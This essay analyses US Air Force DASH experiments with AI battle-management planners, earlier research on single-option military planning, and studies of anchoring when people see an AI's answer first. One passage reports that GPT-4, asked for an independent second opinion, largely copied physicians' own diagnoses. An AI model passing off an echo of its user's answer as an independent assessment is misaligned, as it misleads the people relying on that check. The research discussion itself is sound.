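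Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines in DASH-2 answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. The machines were again about as accurate as people. A single change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

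Other officials gave different multiples. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the battle management team, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures the software was about 120 times faster and produced about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many. They may have been describing different vendors' software, or one may have timed the software alone and the other the whole decision. The software was much faster by either account, but the figures differ too much to rely on a single multiple.

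General Claude also said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he describes the errors as subtle and blames the two-week sprint, which left no time to build in all the checks. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. Missing data probably explains this kind of error. Finney had told DefenseScoop that in some experiments the Air Force had not given the software weather variables, which a person would consider without prompting. People can therefore correct for facts that nobody thought to enter, at least when they know the weapons involved.

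### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

In DASH-3 the software had to produce whole sequences of actions. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software generated courses of action in under one minute, and that 97 per cent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action met the same standard. The organisers watched for hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs, and saw none.

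Ohlund also told Henley that the machine's recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". That doesn't match "under one minute" if both figures are comparisons with 19 minutes. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves 114 seconds, and if "90% faster" means working at 1.9 times the speed, the tool needs ten minutes. One of the figures may include the time people spent reading and choosing, but neither Ohlund nor Henley explains the difference or makes clear whether the 19 minutes was for one option or a set.

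The viability figures matter more, and the public accounts contain little about how the Air Force produced them. Ohlund said that the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes, which suggests that the judges looked at these factors too. Neither he nor Henley said who the judges were, how many plans they rated, or whether they knew which plans came from software. A small sample alone probably wouldn't explain the gap. If the judges had rated only thirty human plans, a result of 48 per cent would be compatible with a true rate between about 30 and 66 per cent, still far below the software's 97. The test conditions are more likely to have distorted the results.

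### How fair was the comparison?

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent appears to cover the human options as a whole. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew. Comparing one side's top performer with the other side's average exaggerates the gap between them, even when the top performer is good. The tools varied in DASH-2, where only about 70 per cent of one vendor's recommendations were valid.

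In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that people and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their probabilities of success. The company behind the winning tool had reorganised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form its program could use. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, whereas the people had to read and remember the package, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered parts.

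Perfect recall is an advantage, and the Air Force was right to count it. But some of the winning score came from people preparing the data, and a headquarters under attack may have nobody free to do that for each new report. A crew with a well-designed reference sheet for the same missiles and jammers would have been a better opponent.

The problems were also outside the crews' normal training. Ohlund said the Air Force deliberately took them out of their comfort zone, gave them one hour and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but had to combine space, cyber, naval and electronic means, using unclassified approximations of the data they normally work with. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. However, in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a mix of junior and senior operators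 who rotated through the seats.

The Air Force can fairly answer that a major war would also bring unfamiliar problems and too little time. The result is good evidence about battle managers facing such conditions, but weaker evidence about a division's plans cell, whose officers have practised their kind of problem for years and have a day or two to solve it.

The short sprint could favour either side. More development would probably improve the weaker tools, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. But each crew had one hour to think, while each company had two weeks to work, with battle managers on hand to correct that work. Some companies may have started even earlier. General Claude said that many vendors from DASH-2 returned for DASH-3, and a U.S. Air Force account of a September 2024 event describes eight industry teams already working on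 the same type of problem.

Weather, which the software had handled badly earlier, played only a small part in DASH-3. Because of the simulation's limits, staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus, although SIGNAL Media, citing Finney, calls it a key one. If the judges ignored cloud over the target when rating plans, the 97 per cent figure does not account for the kind of error that General Claude described after DASH-2.

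These objections shrink the gap by an unknown amount, but 48 per cent is still a low success rate. Under such conditions, a commander who asks for one rival human plan has about an even chance of getting one that works. If he asks for three, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 14 per cent (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52). The real chance is probably higher, because a crew that misunderstands a jammer will misunderstand it in every plan.

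The Air Force has not published a breakdown of why the human plans failed, so it is unclear what the 48 per cent figure implies for human planning. Some plans may have been good ideas with arithmetic errors, such as leaving a tanker short of fuel, that software could probably repair in seconds. Those failures would be a reason only to stop asking people for fuel calculations. If the ideas themselves were hopeless, the commander lost nothing by not hearing them, and the figure could be a reason to stop asking people for ideas.

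### Three hundred solutions, how many ideas?

Viability measures whether a plan could work. It doesn't measure whether two plans differ, and the significance of the large numbers from DASH-2 depends on that. Six thousand solutions for 20 problems is 300 per problem, and 300 plans for attacking one target are unlikely to have 300 different main ideas.

The task itself encouraged variants. The solicitation for DASH-2, reposted by BidNet Direct, calls for software that ranks matches between an effect and the units or weapons that could achieve it, so each solution is a pairing rather than a whole plan. In a hypothetical case, five aircraft, six weapons and ten supporting sensors give 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 combinations. All 300 might be viable ways to bomb the same radar, but none would involve jamming it, flying around it or leaving it alone.

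The task in DASH-3 was wider, but it may also have started from a fixed idea. According to the BidNet Direct posting for that type of problem, the software receives an effect already matched to a weapon or unit, then works out what support is needed and builds the chain of events around it. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance or jamming. These differences matter to the pilot, but the plans are all versions of the same bomber attack rather than rival options.

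Variants are still useful because a commander who already has a second approach worked out can switch to it at once if a new missile battery closes the first. Ohlund values the long list for this reason, but it does much less to protect the commander from adopting the machine's framing of the problem.

The software can also broaden the options a crew considers. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger says that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A space asset might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. He thought a tool for finding options people would otherwise miss was really needed. Battle managers who have trained mostly on aircraft will tend to propose aircraft, so the alternative may come from the software.

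DASH could have measured how often this happened in each direction. Henley lists speed, quantity and quality as the measures in DASH-2. Neither her releases nor Ohlund's interviews contain a count of different main ideas, or a list of what the human plans contained that the machine's lacked. Such a count would need a rule for when two plans are the same, and researchers who build planning software haven't settled on one. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program that searches for better starting configurations for a ground force, and its conclusions list the best way to group the results as an open question.

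A separate experiment at Nellis in June 2025 came closer to the right comparison. Teams responsible for striking fleeting targets used an AI application within the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*, reports that operators also made their own courses of action without relying on the tool, and that observers compared the two sets. She writes that the differences showed the strengths of human judgement, such as intuition, experience and awareness of the situation. She gives no numbers or examples, so readers cannot tell whether the operators had found better ideas or only different ones.

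### The rounds of 2026

The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with more complicated problems. In May it linked all three decisions from the previous year in an event called MASH. Tools from separate companies identified something of interest, matched a weapon to it and generated courses of action. Members of the Space Force joined the crews. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that data analysis was continuing but early trends matched the previous successes. One captain said that a week before, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, and that it could now complete five or six with the tool. Part of that gain may come from the week's practice.

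Linking the tools makes machine framing more of a concern. If the first tool misidentifies an object, the error affects every plan the third tool produces, and all of those plans could still be viable on paper.

Another DASH took place in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed the baseline runs and the runs with vendors' tools in real time, but gives no scores for either. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh trade-offs. Viability will be a less useful measure for such problems, because several plans could be viable and the commander's choice would depend on what he was prepared to lose.

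### A test of what human options add

*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a better way to judge plans, used in an Army experiment in the early 2000s on CADET, a planning aid for brigades. The researchers put planning matrices from CADET and from human staffs into the same visual style and assigned them at random to nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels. The officers gave both kinds essentially the same grades, although CADET's typically took about 20 minutes to produce and the staffs' about 16 person-hours. This method protects against a preference for or against machines. However, the experiment would not have measured new ideas, since the schemes of manoeuvre for its five scenarios were apparently already set.

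A follow-up at Fort Leavenworth tested whether such aids narrow officers' thinking. Eight officers planned by hand while another eight used a suite of aids that included CADET. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports no evidence of a "cookbook approach" and suggests that faster exploration could encourage unconventional plans. Because only one team used each method, the experimenters could not separate the software's effect from differences between the officers.

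A test of rival options written by humans could disguise the origin of each plan, as CADET did, and also count the different ideas. A crew and several AI planners would receive the same order and data, with equal help in preparing that material, and the crew would finish before seeing any machine output. Software would then correct fuel and timing errors in every plan, so that judges would not reject a sound human idea because of its arithmetic. The judges would sort the disguised plans by main idea before rating them for viability. A second group of judges should sort the plans independently, because officers may disagree about what counts as a different idea.

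Suppose the software produces 300 plans for a mission, of which 291 are viable, and the judges sort those into two main ideas. The crew produces three plans, and the only viable one rests on an idea that the software never offered. The crew has raised the Air Force's count of viable plans only from 291 to 292, but it has given the commander a third viable idea. Across many missions, the useful figures would be how often the crew supplies a viable idea that the software lacked, and how often that idea beats the software's best plan against a live opponent.

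The test should also include a second AI planner from another company. If it supplies the missing idea as often as the crew does, it would be a cheaper way to get varied plans, although two planners using the same data could make the same errors. The Air Force may already have enough plans for a first attempt. Seven teams' tools and several human crews worked on the DASH-3 problems, and if the squadron kept their plans, a few officers could sort them by main idea without running another experiment.

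## Single-option planning before AI: US and Swedish tests

Nobody has published a count of the different main ideas in the Nellis crews' plans, and the record from before AI is hardly better. Armies have long taught staffs to produce three courses of action, but researchers who observed American command posts in the 1990s saw officers settle on one plan early and often write the others just to fill the quota. If that was typical, a rule that people must write alternatives to the AI's plans would require something staffs seldom did before AI.

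### A fire chief who made no decisions

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, studied firefighters because they act fast with lives at stake. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts his first interview, in which a fire chief said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. Klein came to think that experienced people like the chief do make decisions, but seldom by comparing options side by side.

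Klein called his account the recognition-primed decision model. Peter Thunholm (2001) draws it as a chain of questions in *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar*, a Swedish slide lecture. The decision maker asks whether the situation is familiar, and looks for more information if it isn't. If it is, he recognizes which goals to pursue, which cues matter, what to expect next, and which actions might work. If events don't match his expectations, he has misread the situation and must look again. Otherwise he imagines carrying out the first action, then goes ahead if it would work, adjusts it if it would nearly work, and moves to the next action if it would fail.

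In the river example, a commander who judges that the enemy is about to withdraw would expect traffic heading east over the highway bridge. If the morning's drone flight shows none, he should doubt that judgment and any plan that relies on the enemy leaving the bridge intact.

In *Strategies of decision making*, Klein (1989) recommended this model to soldiers for most combat and field situations and argued that they had come to rely too much on analysis. Klein (2008) later recalled that other researchers, working separately, had also found that people were not generating and comparing options. Klein and his colleagues found that the first move a skilled chess player thought of was usually a good one. But chess players see the results of thousands of games, and few officers have commanded a brigade in battle.

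### One plan, improved as it goes

In 1999 Klein and John Schmitt, a former Marine captain, turned the description into a method for staffs. Schmitt and Klein, in *A Recognitional Planning Model*, drew on observations of Army, Navy and Marine command posts, where staffs usually ignored the official method unless somebody was checking. Their own method has four overlapping steps:

1. Identify the mission and conceptualise a course of action. The commander does both together, with at most five or six trusted people, because trying out a rough solution helps him understand the problem. He makes a tentative decision here, near the beginning.
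2. Analyse and operationalise the course of action. Specialists check whether supplies, transport and fire support are sufficient, and break the concept into tasks for subordinate units.
3. War-game it. The staff plays its one plan against several enemy plans. Under the official method, it would usually play three plans of its own against the enemy's most likely one.
4. Develop the order, which the staff has been drafting all along.

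A plan that holds up in the war game is adopted without being scored against others. If a different idea comes up during the work, the commander can switch to it or have the staff develop both.

Schmitt and Klein support the method with their own observations rather than a comparison. They report that one division's four-officer planning cell used it to write a change to its orders in 35 minutes. They also say their earlier study of a regimental command post found that commanders produced better options than their staffs in a fraction of the time, but they give no figures. They never saw a war game overturn a plan. They think the earlier analysis had already removed the bad plans, but the war games may also have tested the plans too lightly.

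### Two weeks at Fort Leavenworth

In 2003 the US Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory tried the method at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. It assembled a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers from several Army laboratories and trained them for two days. Over the next five days the staff planned three variations of an offensive in a Caspian Sea scenario, and then a stability and support mission. Researchers observed the staff, handed out questionnaires and interviewed key members.

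The participants estimated that the method took at least 30 per cent less time than the standard process. On a two-day planning effort, that would save about fourteen hours, roughly five times what the narrower Thunderforge claim implies for AI-assisted mission analysis. Many said they were only doing what they always did. They wanted help picturing the battlefield and a fast way to sketch and send out the commander's plan, but never asked for a tool to generate or evaluate courses of action.

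The officers also noticed that they rushed through mission analysis to get to the plan. Some worried that a commander in battle would be too distracted to lead the planning, so the deputy commander led the next round. The method offered an optional exercise called a PreMortem, in which planners look for critical flaws before committing to a plan. The staff insisted on doing it in every round, and did it earlier each time. They apparently didn't miss having second and third options, but they did want an organised way to criticise the plan they had.

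The trial had no second staff using the standard process, so the 30 per cent figure is an impression, and the reported findings include no grades for the plans. Klein and Schmitt helped write both the manual and the published results. The staff also included many retired senior officers, which suits a method that depends on experience. The designers concede that commanders will plan worse on unfamiliar missions, but say that staffs using the standard process will too. That is probably true, but the trial could not show whether both would get worse by the same amount.

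### Thunholm's experiments

Thunholm, an army lieutenant colonel who became a professor, started from a similar complaint. In the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the armed forces* (2021), he says that officers who applied the method they had learned "never finished in time" and began to doubt themselves. *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (Thunholm, 2000) describes that method, which had 21 steps and required the staff officer to write at least two enemy options and three fairly detailed plans of his own, each running to the end of the battle. Thunholm thought this left too little time to understand the situation.

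In his alternative, Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT), the staff works out what the force must achieve, how it could do so, and how it will. The staff normally develops only one plan in detail. He based PUT on Schmitt and Klein's method but distrusted parts of it. Combat is rare, so even experienced officers have few real battles to draw on when recognising a situation. He also thought that the method did nothing to prevent groupthink, did not encourage creativity, and treated the way officers do plan as the way they should.

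In 2000, Thunholm therefore put several sources of disagreement into the early version of PUT. A small parallel cell interprets the mission without seeing the first group's interpretation. The commander and planners each sketch whatever concepts occur to them in a few pen strokes, without judging whether they are realistic, and then say which they favour. Somebody who did not help write the plan plays the enemy, as a small red cell, and another staff member may be assigned to question the plan as a devil's advocate.

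Staffs can drop the parallel group when time is very short. The diagrams in *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) show that the brief version, Quick PUT, also leaves out the sketching of concepts. The staff then still produces a detailed plan but loses the source of rival ideas that takes the least effort.

Thunholm compared PUT with the army's method in two experiments. He planned the first for autumn 2000, with about thirty army officers on a command course, each working alone, and the second for 2001, with whole staffs. According to his 2006 summary, officers using PUT decided significantly faster, and their decisions were on average as good in one study and better in the other. They were more confident in their decisions and rated PUT 5.1 as a method for realistic conditions, against 2.7 for the army's method. Estimates of the planning time saved ranged from about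 20 per cent to more than 25 per cent. In division-level groups, PUT plans were also somewhat bolder, while plans made with the army's method followed doctrinal templates more closely.

The results are good evidence that officers can write fewer detailed plans without obvious harm, but weaker evidence about rival ideas. Thunholm designed the method he was testing, and his summary omits the number of participants and how he measured quality. PUT also changes several things at once, including the commander's role and the use of graphical orders, so the gains may not come from writing fewer options. In 2000 he listed originality among six marks of a good decision, but neither of his later summaries gives a separate result for it.

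His data on when officers decide may matter more. In the 2001 slides, only 2 to 9 per cent said they had decided at the point the method prescribed, and 15 to 50 per cent had decided while still analysing the inputs to the plan. According to the 2006 summary, 90 per cent decided before the "correct" moment. Many officers therefore favoured one option before they had others to compare it with.

A small Australian study had a similar result. For *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, Kardos and Chapman watched two military and three civilian teams plan under time pressure in January 2001 and then fight a computer war game. The teams' behaviour resembled Schmitt and Klein's method more than the official one. Five teams are too few to show much about which method wins battles.

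### Options written to lose

Staff officers who have already settled on a plan must still give the commander two more options. In *RPD*, a memoir, Schmitt describes how a major on his battalion staff explained the way to do this. The plan the staff wanted always went in the middle. Another option was roughly its opposite, to make the wanted plan look good, and the last was one that nobody in his right mind would choose. On that exercise the battalion commander chose the crazy one because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did badly.

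Schmitt and Klein call this a "charade of choice" and say that staffs often produced two inadequate plans as fillers. They don't say how often, and both accounts involve Schmitt, who had campaigned against the standard process for years. Thunholm's timings make the story more plausible but don't prove it. The major's three plans would also have easily passed the distinguishability test, since a plan and its opposite are very different, but a staff can't use that test to find out whether anybody believed in the alternatives.

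Doctrine lets commanders openly direct a single course of action. American doctrine of the early 2000s treated this as an exception, as NATO's current rule does. It reserved the option as a last resort within a shortened planning process and expected the staff to restore skipped steps if it gained time. In Schmitt and Klein's method, by contrast, staffs normally develop one plan and use spare time for more war-gaming. The Marine Corps accepted intuitive decision making in its 1996 manual on command and control, which Schmitt wrote, but the Army kept the standard process.

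Sweden went further, and by 2006 PUT was the only tactical planning method its defence college taught to army and navy officers, although Wallin writes in *Rethinking military planning* that it is used mainly at lower tactical levels. *The 7-Step Model*, a US Army monograph, argues for keeping a deliberate process because the future enemy may use unfamiliar tactics and promotion keeps putting officers in jobs that are new to them, but it also recommends adding Schmitt and Klein's method to doctrine for suitably experienced leaders.

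### What the machine's option replaces

Requiring staffs to fully develop three human plans in addition to the machine's would probably preserve a formality. Staffs under pressure seldom produced three serious plans before AI, and an officer who already likes the machine's plan can write a bad alternative as easily as the major wrote his. A headquarters that counts human plans would record this as success.

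But the one plan that staffs took seriously came from a person's own reading of the situation, and a commander who starts from a machine's option loses much of that reading. He can still imagine carrying out the option and notice that the trucks will be late, but he has not formed his own expectations and may take them from the machine's draft. In the river example, he would then have no particular reason to ask why the bridge is empty.

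Schmitt and Klein saw something similar when one cell handed a plan to another. Much of the understanding gained in planning was lost, and the people who had to carry out the plan often didn't use its documents because they didn't know the logic behind them. A commander who receives a finished plan from an AI planner is in a similar position. Schmitt and Klein's view that software was unsuited to inventing courses of action looks outdated given what COA-GPT and the Nellis tools can do, but the loss of understanding is a reason for commanders to plan even when the software is good.

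A less demanding safeguard would be for people to sketch one concept before anyone looks at the AI planner's options. The argument at Fort Leavenworth for involving the commander early was that twenty minutes of his time at the start was better than ten hours of repairing a bad plan. The staff could then treat the AI's plan as an alternative that came up during planning, and the commander could compare the two by imagining what each would lead to.

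The commander may become attached to his sketch, particularly after the staff has spent hours improving it, and his experience may fit the last war better than this one. He may also draw the same bridge attack as the AI planner, which would leave him without a rival option. Their agreement would still be some evidence for the attack if he had worked only from division's order and his own map.

The sketch would have to come early. If up to half of officers settle on a plan while still analysing the inputs, banning them from looking at the machine's options does little good once software has drafted the mission analysis, as it did at Fort Polk. Swedish and Norwegian officers had a chance to examine this in 2025, when they jointly tested an AI decision support system during the exercise Comprehensive Shield to explore how AI affects the planning process (Swedish Defence University, *AI tested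 in military operational planning exercise*, 2025). Such a test would be a good place to ask Thunholm's question of when each officer settled on a plan, and what he had read by then.

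## Deciding before or after seeing the machine's answer: the experiments

Thunholm wanted to know when officers settle on a plan. Researchers in medicine and computing have gone further by controlling what people see before they settle. One group gets the machine's answer at the start, and another must write down its own answer first. These experiments are the closest thing to a test of planning before seeing the machine's answer, and they only partly support it. People who answer first end up with answers less like the machine's, but whether they decide better depends on how good the machine is, how much time they have, and what they do when the two answers differ. The participants were radiologists, doctors and people recruited online, and they worked alone, whereas a staff plans as a group.

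### Radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to read X-rays of 40 dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. Eleven saw the AI's estimates alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the estimates and could revise it. The researchers favoured images on which earlier experts had disagreed, to make any anchoring more likely to appear.

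When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists agreed with it in 71 per cent of cases if they saw the flag at once and in 65 per cent if they had answered first. The gap is modest and, with so few participants, uncertain. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 per cent, while the AI alone scored 94. Seeing the AI's answer early helped the radiologists when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

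The eight who answered first made 10,560 judgements and changed only 70 after seeing the AI's. That is about 5 per cent of the judgements on which they had disagreed with it, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also rated the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first kept them independent partly because they took little notice of the advice. A staff that has spent a day on its own plan may also take little notice of the AI's, so the person who compares the two should probably be the commander, or at least somebody who didn't write either plan.

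Anchoring was weak on findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists who saw the AI's flag at once agreed with it in 67 per cent of these cases, against 65 per cent for those who gave their own answer first. On less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Planners may likewise judge the main attack for themselves but accept a march time without checking it. In planning, though, it is hard to know beforehand which details are minor.

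Answering before they saw the machine's answer did not measurably slow the radiologists, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But drafting a provisional course of action takes hours, while entering a provisional diagnosis takes a few clicks.

### Does deciding first beat a short delay?

Cognitive forcing uses devices such as checklists, enforced pauses and a rule that people must decide first to stop them from accepting an answer automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such devices. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion at once with an explanation.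 The others had to either click for the suggestion, wait thirty seconds for it, or decide before seeing it and then revise.

On questions the AI got wrong, 49 per cent of the people working without it found the ingredient to remove, compared with 27 per cent of those with forcing and 8 per cent of those shown a suggestion and explanation at once. Forcing therefore recovered just under half of the loss. Across all the questions it made almost no difference, because the AI was usually right. People using the AI scored 57 per cent with forcing and 56 per cent without it, and people with no AI scored 42 per cent. COA-GPT also supplies an argument for each of its plans, which resembles showing a suggestion and explanation at once, the condition in which people caught the fewest errors.

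The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so deciding first was not clearly better than a thirty-second delay. A delay takes a staff much less work than making its own plan, but it doesn't give the commander a written option to compare with the machine's.

Participants liked the forcing designs less, and forcing most helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and warns that physicians can tire of alerts. An officer who must fill in a "human option" box forty times during an exercise will probably tire of it too.

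*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking a fuel calculation is easier than planning an attack. But checking whether a problem statement leaves out a crossing may take as much work as writing a new one, so the staff might as well write its own first.

### Doctors who answered first, and an AI that copied them

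An AI planner gives a staff pages of text, and a trial with doctors comes closer to that than the Mars study, in which radiologists saw a percentage and a flag. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 American physicians between two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4 on written cases based on real patients. One group of 27 could use the AI from the outset. The other 43 first wrote their own diagnoses and next steps using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI replied with its own assessment and a comparison with theirs.

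Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's output averaged 75 per cent at first and 82 after seeing it. Doctors who started with the AI averaged 85, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better. Answering first also took 57 seconds longer on a case of about eleven minutes, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

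Unlike the radiologists, these doctors used what they were shown. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The side-by-side comparison, with criticism of both sets of answers, may have made the advice easier to accept than a bare percentage. A staff that plans first could ask for the same kind of comparison, with its own option beside the machine's and the disagreements listed.

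Answering first protected the doctors' own judgement, but the trial also showed that their answers influenced the AI's second opinion. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctors' first diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not.

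A staff could easily repeat this mistake. An officer might type in the brigade's concept for a crossing at the bend, ask for alternatives, and get back several versions of the same crossing, which would look like confirmation. The staff can avoid this with little effort by giving the AI planner the order and the data in a fresh session, saving the planner's options unread, and bringing in the staff's own plan only when it is time to compare them.

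### Good advice that people reject

When the machine is more accurate than the person, sticking to a first answer can lower accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested doctors on difficult kidney cases. With AI suggestions, 57.5 per cent of their answers included the right diagnosis among the top three, against 37.2 per cent without. The AI alone reached 77.1 per cent. Doctors seldom abandoned a right first answer after seeing the AI's suggestions, so most of the gap between the assisted doctors and the AI alone came from good advice that the doctors did not use.

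*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a similar result with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode AI advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and that the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those trials. Better explanations changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad.

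People often give advice less weight the further it is from their own first judgement, according to the studies cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), although in one of them clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed. If officers behave like most people, a staff that has settled on the bridge will readily accept the machine's refinements to the bridge attack. It will be most sceptical of a machine option to cross at the bend, the only option that would widen the commander's choice.

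*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. This is only weak evidence against planning first, because clinicians in a sequential hand-off may not have given a first answer and then revised it.

All of these tasks have a right answer, which the machine usually found more often than the person did, whereas a course of action can't be checked against a right answer. The commander asks for a rival option in case the machine has missed something, and he can accept that the rival will often be worse. But it is still a problem for him if a staff attached to its own plan also rejects the machine's correct calculations.

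### What happens when time is short

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested order and time pressure together, which matters for a headquarters. Their 393 participants, recruited online, played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted. They had to write an essay defending their decision, using seven documents of uneven quality. This task is closer to staff work than reading an X-ray is, because participants had to weigh conflicting sources and justify a choice.

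Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot with access to all the documents was available for questions during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays gained a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's reliability, and lost points for made-up content, writing errors and repetition.

| Access to the AI | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
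|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes could be due to chance. The late group's poor result at 10 minutes comes partly from the experiment's design, because they had the chatbot for just over three minutes and 38 per cent said they couldn't use it effectively.

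In a pilot with no time limit, people took about 20 minutes. The "too little" condition gave people 10 minutes, about half the time they would have chosen, and the "enough" condition gave them 30. Harrell estimates that the full planning method takes two days, so a division with one day is probably in the position of the people with 10 minutes. Scaling from minutes to days is a guess, but it suggests that requiring every staff to plan first, whatever the deadline, would sometimes leave the commander with a worse plan.

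People who started with the AI also remembered less. After 30 minutes, participants without it could correctly summarise about three of the seven documents, compared with two for those who had it throughout. An officer who has to change the plan at night needs to remember what was in the reports.

However, people who had 30 minutes and no AI wrote one-sided essays. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 4.41, compared with 2.49 for people who had only 10 minutes. Late access to the AI cut the gap to 3.42 without reducing the number of arguments. Eight people who had written only objections to the offer added about two arguments in its favour once they could ask the chatbot. When the deadline is long, planning first and then asking the machine for the other side's case seems better than working alone to the end.

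### Ideas that resemble the machine's

So far the question has been how well people judge options, but staffs also have to invent rival ones. Psychologists have long known that seeing an example makes this harder. People tend to produce variations on an example they have just seen, which is called design fixation. Kohn and Smith found that people who saw others' ideas while brainstorming produced less varied ideas themselves. A staff that begins with the operations officer sketching a plan on the whiteboard is therefore likely to lose some variety even before it uses an AI planner.

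Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested the effect with GPT-4. Sixty people had to find ideas supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use the model from the start, and the other half only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

The researchers measured how much the wording of each person's ideas overlapped with that of the model's ideas. The similarity score was clearly higher for people who began with the model (0.90) than for those who began alone (0.65). Those who began alone also submitted more ideas, 5.6 against 3.9 on average, but this difference could be chance, and the requirement that they write three ideas first may have raised their number. They took about 24 per cent longer. One participant who began with the model wrote that its speed "makes me feel like there is no point in putting in the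 thought".

The order made no significant difference to how varied each person's own ideas were. But one person's ideas can be varied even if they all come from the machine. If an AI planner offers ten planners the same list of four ideas, and each brings three quite different ones from it to a meeting, each contribution looks as varied as it would have without the machine. The meeting has only four ideas, though, where ten people working alone might have brought a dozen. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson and others with this pattern, in which groups using a language model produced a less varied pool of ideas than groups using another creativity tool. The language model users also felt less responsible for the ideas.

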